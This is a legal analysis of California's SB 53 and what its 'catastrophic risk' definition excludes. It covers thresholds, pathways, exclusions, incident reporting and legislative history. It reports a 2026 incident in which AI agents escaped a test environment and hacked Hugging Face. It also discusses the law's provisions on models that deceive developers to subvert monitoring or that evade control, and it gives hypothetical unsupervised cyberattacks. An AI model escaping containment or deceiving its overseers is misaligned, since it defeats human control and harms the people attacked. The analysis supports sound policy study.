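# What California's SB 53 leaves out of "catastrophic risk": its exclusions and causation limits

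## What is SB 53, and what depends on its definition of catastrophic risk?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law covering the most heavily trained AI models and the companies that build them. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, it made California the first state to place broad safety and transparency duties on developers of advanced models. The companies it covers must publish how they handle the most serious risks from their models, report certain accidents to the state, and leave employees free to warn of dangers.

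Most of the Act's duties apply only to risks that meet its definition of "catastrophic risk". Roughly, the term means the risk that a model helps to cause mass casualties, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident and in one of three listed ways. The definition also excludes three sources of risk.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also matters outside California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" as SB 53. That definition relies on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 was still California's main law on frontier AI in mid-November 2026. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to be audited.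 *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop further safety rules, but the order does not change SB 53.

### Who must comply

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model), so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

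A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started training one and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a research institute on AI law, lists xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Other companies may also qualify, because the test depends on how much computing power a developer uses for training, which outsiders often cannot see. The list can also grow quickly, since a company becomes a frontier developer on the day it begins a big enough training run.

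Only the state Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer faces no fine under that clause for neglecting its duties under the Act, such as reporting incidents.

### The definition, piece by piece

Section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code defines catastrophic risk. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a safer guide than summaries, which can leave out that serious injuries count as well as deaths. The opening synopsis of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. LawAI's executive summary also refers to fifty deaths. Both documents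 give the full wording later, but someone who read only the summaries would wrongly rule out a chemical release that put 200 people in intensive care and killed nobody.

The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer has to apply it before anything has gone wrong. The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and a risk is material if it is large enough to bear on a decision. Lawmakers did not specify how probable a mass-casualty event must be for the risk to be material, so the threshold could be one chance in a hundred or one in a million. LawAI calls catastrophic risk a high bar that is difficult to calculate, and worries that the uncertainty will deter employees from coming forward.

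The definition also requires a link between the company and the harm. The risk must be that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the harm. This covers unreleased models, including one that a company runs only for its own research and one stored on a server from which someone might steal it. The risk itself must also be "material", and the Act gives no standard for judging whether a risk or a contribution is material.

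Then there is the size of the harm:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; or
- property damage or property loss of more than $1 billion.

The harm has to exceed one of these figures, so exactly 50 victims or exactly $1 billion falls short. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Harm that falls just short of both thresholds does not qualify, because casualties and damage cannot be combined.

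Property can be "tangible or intangible", which leaves room for losses that are not physical, such as destroyed data. But under a separate rule in section 22757.16, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. If an AI-run attack ruins $300 million worth of a company's systems and the company's market value then falls by $5 billion, the damage under the Act is $300 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this rule as a fourth exclusion, but unlike the other three, it governs how damage is added up, whatever the source of the risk. The Act does not expressly address other economic losses, such as the sales a shop loses during an outage, and it is debatable whether those are "loss of property".

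The harm must also arise from "a single incident", which may exclude a great deal. LawAI gives the example of a model that could kill hundreds of people through separate channels and on different dates. The law might treat these deaths as several incidents, and the risk might then not count as catastrophic, however high the total. The Act contains no test for where one incident ends and another begins.

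Last, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things. These are the pathways:

1. Giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
2. Acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
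3. "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

The pathways limit the Act to certain kinds of conduct, however bad the outcome. They don't include expert-level help with a conventional bomb. Arson is not one of the named crimes, although another pathway might cover a model that started a fire. The largest gap of this kind, which LawAI points out, is that the Act does not cover the risk of a model committing a cyberattack, murder or theft at a human's direction, whatever the scale.

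Only a risk that has come through all of these conditions meets the exclusions, in section 22757.11(c)(2):

- The public-information exclusion removes risk from a model's output if the public can also get the information, "in a substantially similar form", from somewhere other than a foundation model.
- The federal-activity exclusion removes risk from lawful activity of the federal government.
- The other-software exclusion removes risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

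The exclusions arrived late in the bill's passage, as part of a broader narrowing to meet objections from opponents.

### The duties that use the term

Six sets of duties draw on the definition, some more heavily than others.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where the definition comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The framework consists of protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks |
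| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with extra contents for large ones | Only the extra contents concern catastrophic risk |
| Send OES summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management |
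| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident mention catastrophic risk |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | A parallel definition in the Labor Code sets which dangers employees may report |

In its framework, the company must describe the thresholds at which it would treat a model's capabilities as a possible catastrophic risk, the safeguards it would then apply, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it reviews these before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. All of these steps depend on what could count as a catastrophic risk, so the framework doesn't have to include thresholds, safeguards or outside assessment for a danger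 outside the definition.

Only part of the transparency report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all of this in the system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

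Developers send the summaries on internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to OES in writing. An online portal, described on OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts these summaries as well as incident reports from developers and the public. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, OES will publish an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information on incidents.

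The definition also limits the ban on false statements, though less obviously. A frontier developer breaks the Act if it says something materially untrue or misleading about the catastrophic risk its models pose, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a company falsely claims that its model refuses to help human criminals with hacking. A human would direct such an attack, so the second pathway does not cover it, and the claim may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. That would make the main ban hard to use, though the company could still be liable under ordinary law on deceptive business practices or under the Act's separate ban on false statements about the company's compliance with its own framework.

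Section 1107 of the Labor Code contains a second definition of catastrophic risk, for whistleblowers. It repeats the first almost word for word, including the thresholds and exclusions, but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore warn about one of the company's smaller models, which the framework need not mention. The protection for warnings about catastrophic risk applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that, oddly, a risk of 49 deaths appears not to be bad enough. An older section of the Labor Code, which does not use the definition, protects all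 employees who report that the company is breaking the law, including SB 53.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds of event:

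1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. **No mention of catastrophic risk.**
2. Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". **Mentions it.**
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. **No mention of catastrophic risk.**
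4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". **Mentions it.**

The exclusions can therefore make an incident unreportable under the second or fourth item, but neither they nor the thresholds directly affect the other two. The first and third items require physical harm to at least one person, though the injury need not be serious. A theft of model weights that injures nobody is not reportable under the first item, even if the thief now holds a dangerous model. (The whistleblower version of the first item is wider and also covers property damage.) Only the fourth item can apply before any harm has happened, and it depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

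That tie mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena set aside the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. On the fourth, they thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to elicit such behavior. They thought the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", was the hardest to meet, because the damage fell far short of the mass harm in the definition. Their reading is contestable, since better autonomous hacking is close to what the second pathway describes. But a deputy director of OES told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according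 to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

### What falling outside the definition does, and what it leaves alone

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "very light-touch approach" and noted that it requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks but prescribes no particular standards. No provision forbids releasing a model above some level of danger. However, a large frontier developer must do what its own framework promises or face a civil penalty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting companies to choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. On this view, a narrower definition of catastrophic risk reduces the evidence the law produces.

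When a risk falls under an exclusion, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to assess it, plan for it or report on it, but the exclusion doesn't give the developer immunity. Section 5(c) of the bill makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties" under other law, and adds that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". For example, if a model explains how to make a poison using information that is also in a public library, the public-information exclusion may keep that risk out of the company's framework. If someone uses the explanation to kill, the killer is still guilty of murder, and the victims' families can still sue the developer for negligence. The families might well lose, but the ordinary rules of tort law would decide the case. Similarly, OES placed the Hugging Face breach below the reporting threshold, but Attorney General Rob Bonta still announced an investigation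 into it, as Mission Local reported.

A company can also write a framework that covers risks outside the definition, such as cyberattacks under human direction. It is unclear whether the Attorney General could penalize the company for breaking those additional commitments. The penalty applies when a company fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which seems to mean the whole document. But the Act defines such a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a company could argue that anything beyond those is voluntary.

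A narrow definition could increase regulation in one respect. Section 5(f) overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If the term has the same meaning there, the override would not cover local rules about risks outside the definition, so cities would be freer to regulate those risks than the ones it includes.

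### One case through the tests

Suppose that a frontier model, running with no human supervision, attacks the control systems of a chemical plant and causes a chemical release that seriously injures 40 people and does $900 million of damage. Is the risk of such an event a catastrophic risk under SB 53?

The Act applies to the developer because the model is over the computing threshold. The conduct fits the second pathway, an unsupervised cyberattack. But even if the developer could have foreseen the attack and the model contributed materially, the harm is too small to meet the definition, which requires more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. This case involves 40 people and $900 million. No exclusion comes into play, so it doesn't matter whether the attack method was public knowledge or what other software was involved.

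The developer must assess risk in advance, so what matters is how much harm such an attack could foreseeably have caused. An attack on a plant that injured 40 people might have injured 400 on a windier day. If so, the risk was catastrophic even though the outcome was not. It is less clear whether the event would then be reportable as the second kind of incident, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena appear to read that item as requiring harm above the thresholds. The event might still be reportable as the third kind of incident if the attack amounted to a loss of control of the model, which is covered from the first injury onward.

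Suppose instead that the same model uses one software flaw to break into ten companies over a month and does $200 million of damage at each. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, so the case passes the size test if the break-ins count as a single incident. If they count as ten, each falls $800 million short and none meets the definition. There is a decent argument for one incident, since one model exploits one flaw in one continuous effort, and section 5(b) requires courts to construe the Act liberally to serve its purposes. But the break-ins have different victims and dates, which is close to the pattern of separate channels and times that worries LawAI.

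If the attack on the chemical plant had seriously injured 60 people, the case would meet the size threshold without counting the property damage, and the exclusions would then matter. If the attack was a lawful operation of a federal agency, the federal-activity exclusion would remove it. If the model played only a trivial part in an attack that other software carried out, the other-software exclusion would remove it. On those facts, though, the developer would already have argued that the case failed the main definition, which also requires a material contribution.

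## Why were the exclusions added, and what did they replace?

Two of SB 53's three exclusions are reworked clauses from SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Wiener wrote in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. The third, for federal activity, was new. SB 53 still had no exclusions on 8 July 2025, judging by the summary that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing that month, but the version of 5 September had all three.

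### What SB 1047 excluded

Exclusions mattered more in SB 1047 than they do in SB 53. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". If a violation killed or injured someone, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. Critical harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. A catch-all provision also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

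Developers had good reason to want firm limits in SB 1047, given its open-ended list of harms and its penalties. SB 53 has a closed list, smaller penalties and no ban on release. Its exclusions mostly free a developer from having to write about a risk, while an exclusion in SB 1047 would have freed it from having to prevent a harm.

SB 1047 had three exclusions of its own:

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
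|---|---|---|
| Public information | Information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without the help of a covered model or a derivative of one | Information that the public can also get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model |
| Other software | Harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause or enable the harm | Harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm |
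| The developer's part | Harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable | No exclusion, because the main definition already requires a material contribution from the developer's conduct |
| Federal activity | No exclusion | Lawful activity of the federal government |

SB 53 widens the public-information exclusion by dropping SB 1047's words "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person". If a method for making a nerve agent appears only in a specialist journal, an ordinary person might never find it, so SB 1047 would probably still have covered the risk from a model that repeats it. Under SB 53, the information must be publicly accessible, whether or not an ordinary person could find it. But it must also be public in a "substantially similar form". This requirement narrows the exclusion and may restore much of what the deleted words protected,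 because a paper for professional chemists is not obviously similar in form to coaching for a beginner.

SB 53 also narrows the exclusion by changing which sources count, which is the clearest of the three edits. In SB 1047, a covered model was, roughly, one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A developer could therefore have claimed the exclusion by pointing to any smaller or cheaper AI model that gave the same answer. The exclusion would have grown as small models improved, without any change to the law. Under SB 53, information available only from other foundation models does not count as public, whatever their size, so the law covers more risks.

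The other-software exclusion made more sense in SB 1047, which held developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, including copies combined with other software. Without some limit, a developer might have been responsible for a dangerous product in which its model played no important role. SB 53 has no concept of a derivative, so the exclusion is less necessary.

The new wording is also slightly narrower. Suppose a model chooses the most damaging moment to attack a hospital network, and a separate program then locks the hospital's files. SB 1047's exclusion might have applied because the model didn't make the program any more capable. SB 53's exclusion depends on whether the model contributed to the harm itself, and choosing the moment arguably contributed to it.

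The federal-activity exclusion, by contrast, only removes coverage. SB 1047's safety duties did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with a developer's contract with a federal body, but they still applied to every other use of the same model. SB 53 has a similar contract clause in section 5(d), but it also adds the exclusion, which requires neither a contract nor a conflict.

### What changed between July and September 2025

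PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a page that tracks the bill, lists amended versions dated 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. Wiener had agreed to strengthen the bill for a hearing on 16 July, for example by requiring outside audits from 2030, and the 17 July version followed a day later. The committee counts the exclusions among changes made after it approved the bill in July, so they were almost certainly added in one of the September versions.

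The July bill let a large developer exclude whole models from its safety protocol on the ground that they posed no material catastrophic risk. The developer had to publish how it did so, which the committee understood to include the criteria and the rationale. The September bill dropped that requirement and added nothing similar for the exclusions from "catastrophic risk". A company that leaves a risk out of its framework because the information is in textbooks therefore has no express duty to disclose the omission.

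Lawmakers rewrote the main definition at the same time. In July, a catastrophic risk had to involve the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, a threshold the committee thought would capture only "the most dire situations". By September, lawmakers had widened the definition by lowering the threshold to more than 50. A chemical release that seriously injured 60 people would not have met the threshold in July but would meet it now.

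Other changes narrowed the definition. The July bill counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September bill kept only the single incident. SB 1047 had also allowed for "a series of cyberattacks". In the earlier example of ten break-ins through one software flaw, the July wording would have counted the $2 billion of damage together, at least as a course of conduct. Losing that wording probably matters more for software than the lower casualty number does, because software can do the same modest damage in many places.

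The September version also:

- covered only frontier models, where the July version covered any foundation model from a large developer;
- required that a model act with no meaningful human oversight, where the July version required only "limited human intervention";
- replaced "a serious or violent felony", a category that in California includes arson and kidnapping, with murder and assault, while keeping extortion and theft;
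- dropped help with a cyberattack, as distinct from carrying one out.

The reporting rules also changed after July. The July text would have required a developer to report any case in which a model deceived it to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this. Later amendments added the condition that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and removed property damage from the item on loss of control. Both changes are relevant to the Hugging Face breach of 2026, which OES placed below the reporting threshold. Under the July wording, limited financial damage could have been enough to make a loss of control reportable, and deception would not have had to meet the catastrophic risk condition, the hardest one to satisfy.

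### The marginal-risk principle

In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He did not criticize the bill's exclusions, at least in the long passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

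The report advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what earlier technology already made possible. It compared models with search engines. For example, a model adds no marginal risk by giving a would-be poisoner a recipe that a search engine would have provided just as easily, but it does add risk if it corrects the poisoner's mistakes until the recipe works.

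The committee used this principle to justify the definition of catastrophic risk, reasoning that each pathway describes something that required expert knowledge before frontier models. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person in making a new one. A large cyberattack used to require a skilled computer scientist, but a model can write the malicious code and find the weak points by itself.

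The dates don't fit a simple account in which the exclusions came from the marginal-risk principle, although the public-information exclusion does look like an application of it. SB 1047 had excluded public information a year before the Working Group reported. The committee made the marginal-risk argument in July 2025, when its summary of the bill contained no exclusions, and repeated it in September with few changes. The September passage kept the July phrase "rights in money or property", which the bill no longer used. In both months the committee used the argument to defend the pathways and never offered it as a reason for the exclusions.

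The report may still have influenced the wording. It compares foundation models with "prior technologies", and SB 53 likewise compares a model's output with sources other than foundation models, whereas SB 1047 had allowed a comparison with smaller AI models. This is an inference from the two texts. In the enacted law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature credits the Working Group with "sound principles" but does not mention marginal risk.

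The marginal-risk principle is a reason to read the public-information exclusion narrowly. The committee's example of added danger was a model that combines public information into usable guidance. If the exclusion covered all guidance drawn from public information, it would remove the case the committee used to explain why the law was needed. The principle doesn't support the federal-activity exclusion, because a model can add just as much danger when a federal agency uses it as when anyone else does. That exclusion must have another justification, but the committee didn't give one.

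### Who wanted the narrowing

The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also added "various exemptions", and the committee's examples are the public-information exclusion, the federal-activity exclusion and the rule on equity losses. The committee does not name the other-software exclusion, but its list of examples is not complete, so lawmakers may have added that exclusion for the same reason.

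The committee also did not identify who had asked for the exclusions. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration", meaning Newsom's. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also described negotiating with the administration and stakeholders to address "good faith concerns about large developers". Wiener went through the main amendments one by one but did not mention the exclusions, and nobody else at the hearing raised them.

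The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the recent changes but still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee printed much of their joint letter, and the exclusions don't appear in that text. The groups wanted a wider law in one respect, arguing that small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, could also build dangerous models. They also wanted a 60-day period to correct violations, and they complained that the danger a whistleblower must allege is too subjective.

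One of the groups' requests was close to the subject of the other-software exclusion. They wanted the bill to state that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. If lawmakers meant the exclusion to address this request, it did so only partly at best. Retraining a model is not obviously the same as combining it with other software, and harm from a combination is still covered if the model contributes materially to it.

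Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, supported the bill in its September form. In its letter, the company acknowledged that the bill was not perfect but did not discuss what the definition left out. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

Safety advocates mostly accepted the narrower bill. Billen called the final version "an essential step forward", and the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, restated its support at the hearing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, but that judgment was about the whole bill. It is hard to find an advocate who publicly defended or attacked the exclusions in particular. The Senate's floor analysis of the September bill includes a letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies, but the letter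 seems to describe an earlier version. It still has incident reports going to the Attorney General, which the September amendments had ended.

This silence is weak evidence that people approved of the exclusions. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. At the hearing, each side had two witnesses with two minutes each. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1, and the full Assembly passed it 45 to 7 the next day. A court looking for the exclusions' purpose will find almost no discussion of them in these records.

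### The copies in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took its final form. The act originally had a stricter causation test, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts with California's. Later amendments gave the act the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Wording that California settled within a few weeks is now also law in New York, and a court's reading of it in one state could influence courts in the other.

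It is less clear whether Illinois copied the three exclusions. SB 315 shares SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so it also needs a definition of catastrophic risk. California's would be the obvious one to borrow, but the shared incident definition does not establish that Illinois borrowed the exclusions too. If Illinois left them out, the same event could be reportable there but not in California, even though both laws list the same incidents.

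## When is information "otherwise publicly accessible"?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, repeats the three exclusions word for word, so courts in three states may have to interpret the same public-information exclusion.

Whether the exclusion covers "information that a frontier model outputs" depends on the meaning of "otherwise", "publicly accessible", "a substantially similar form" and "a source other than a foundation model". Of these terms, SB 53 defines only "frontier model" and "foundation model".

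The phrase about form matters most, because much of what a model can explain about weapons comes from public text that few users could assemble themselves. The exclusion covers a great deal of dangerous help if a model's synthesis of scattered facts counts as similar in form to those facts, but little more than repeating public text if it doesn't.

### Information and actions

Text and computer code are both information that people can read, copy and pass on. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers what an AI agent does. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and it acts by producing text, such as a command to close a valve. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the definition of an AI model refers to "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments", so an output can be more than an answer to a question. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies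 because its agent only sent commands printed in a plant's public manual.

The argument that the exclusion also covers a model's actions is weak. The exclusion applies to information that a model outputs, and only if the public can get the same information elsewhere. A model that closes a valve has taken an action, even if anyone can look up the command it used. The pathways also list "providing" assistance separately from "engaging in conduct". Many cyberattacks rely on known techniques, so excluding actions that use them would remove much of the second pathway.

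If a model writes an attack program and a person chooses to run it, the program is information. But the second pathway would not normally cover that attack, because it applies only to what a model does without meaningful human oversight. The exclusion therefore matters mainly for the first pathway, expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.

### Which sources are public

US export controls have long separated public from non-public information. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, require a license to send certain technology to certain countries, but they do not apply to information that is already "published". The regulations don't bind a California court interpreting SB 53, but they show which cases are hard to classify.

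**Paywalls.** The current federal export rule, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats information as published if it is available through subscriptions that anyone can buy, libraries open to the public, or public websites. An older version also limited the price. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), a consulting firm's chip-manufacturing manuals cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000. They remained controlled because the price was far above the cost of making and distributing them. The current rule has no price limit, and neither does SB 53. A journal article that anyone can buy for $40 is probably publicly accessible, but a manual that a firm sells only to its own clients probably isn't.

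**Obscure sources.** The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its September 2016 questions and answers, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), that a doctoral thesis is not "published" if it is not readily available in the university's library. The agency is more lenient with web pages. When it consulted on the current rule, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because a site could be obscure and the rule did not specify how long a post had to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. The agency still confirmed in the final rule, also titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), that such posts count as published. SB 53 has the same problem with obscure sources, and its text gives less guidance because lawmakers dropped the word "reasonably", which was in SB 1047.

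**Leaks.** A third commenter noted that the export rule did not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and left such cases to other laws. However, the export rule covers only unclassified information, so a leaked classified weapon design does not become "published". SB 53 has no such limit and doesn't require a source to be lawful. People can access information they aren't entitled to, so on a literal reading a stolen design on an open forum counts as "publicly accessible". The marginal-risk principle supports this uncomfortable result, because a model adds little by repeating what anyone can download.

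The exclusion applies if the information "is" publicly accessible, in the present tense, so it can also stop applying if public access ends. Suppose a journal withdraws a paper on a dangerous virus after a developer has trained a model on it, and no public copy survives. The model may still be able to reproduce the method, but the exclusion no longer applies. A developer that relies on the exclusion would have to keep checking that the information was still public.

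### Is a synthesis similar to its parts?

Suppose ten scientific papers each describe one part of making a chemical weapon, and no public source describes the whole process. A broad reading of the exclusion requires comparing the facts a model gives with those in the papers, while a narrow reading requires comparing the model's help as a whole with anything the public could find in one place.

| What the model does | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
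|---|---|---|
| Repeats a passage from one paper | Excluded | Excluded |
| Translates or paraphrases the passage | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Picks the ten papers out of thousands and puts their steps in order | Excluded | Covered |
| Corrects an error in one of the papers | Excluded if the correction is public | Covered if the correction is part of wider guidance |
| Coaches a beginner for a month and works out why each attempt failed | Excluded to the extent that each piece of advice is public | Covered |

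In the last row, the answer depends on how much of the output is compared at once. A university library might contain the information in every sentence of a month of coaching, yet have nothing that resembles the coaching as a whole. SB 53 doesn't specify which comparison to make.

The word "form" favors the narrow reading. Lawmakers could have excluded all information that is publicly accessible, but they added that it must be accessible in a similar form, and courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. On the other hand, "substantially similar" is a loose phrase, and may be there only to stop trivial differences, such as a change of language, from defeating the exclusion. (Lawyers will know the phrase from copyright law, which can protect an original selection and arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves. It's doubtful that lawmakers had copyright in mind.)

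The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a public source, and another California Legislature bill analysis repeats the phrase. "The same" is stricter than the Act's word, "similar", but the committee used the Act's wording a page later, so the paraphrase may just be careless.

### What the committee's search-engine example adds

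The committee's contrast between a search engine and a frontier model is better evidence, because the danger in the committee's pathogen example comes from what the model does with public facts.

The committee made a similar point about biological weapons, citing a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to test whether people without training could get help creating a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had a list of four potential pandemic pathogens, protocols for making them, and ways to find DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Much of this was presumably public, although the committee did not check. The committee was concerned because language models combine expertise from different fields and present it accessibly.

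California courts start from the words of a statute. If the words have more than one reasonable meaning, as these do, courts may consult legislative history, and they often treat committee analyses as evidence of what lawmakers understood a bill to do. An analysis can help a court choose between plausible readings but cannot override the text. This analysis deserves less weight than usual because its search-engine passage predates the exclusions. The passage is good evidence of the danger lawmakers had in mind, but only indirect evidence of how much of that danger they later meant to exclude.

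### The "ordinary person" debate of 2024

SB 1047's reference to an "ordinary person" caused disagreement in 2024. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained that the bill covered only marginal risks, not weapon "cookbooks that are easily googleable". In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that every AI model then in existence counted as a public source, because none was large enough for the bill to cover.

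Others thought the phrase gave developers too little protection. A commenter on the copy of *Guide to SB 1047* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, called it "a pretty low bar, since an ordinary person isn't good at writing viruses". On that view, a model could fall outside the exclusion just because it could program competently. The disagreement was partly about whether the ordinary person only had to be able to find the information or also had to be able to understand and use it. For example, a graduate virology textbook is easy to borrow, but most people couldn't do much with it.

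A developer defending the broad reading of SB 53 would point out that lawmakers knew of this phrase and removed it. That is a fair argument about access, but it doesn't settle what form the information must take, because SB 1047 had no requirement about form.

### The case for a broad reading

Language models usually select, rephrase and combine material from their sources rather than copy it, even when a school student asks how nerve agents affect the body. If every rearrangement counted as a new form, the exclusion would apply to almost nothing, and courts avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. The broad reading is also easier for developers to apply, because a company can search for a fact to see whether it is public but can't easily measure how much clearer its model's explanation is than a textbook's.

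It also seems unfair to treat an explanation as more dangerous when a model gives it than when a person does. Teachers, librarians and popular science writers all make public facts easier to find and understand, and nobody asks them to publish plans for catastrophic risk. An excellent video course on microbiology might help a thousand students and also help one person commit murder.

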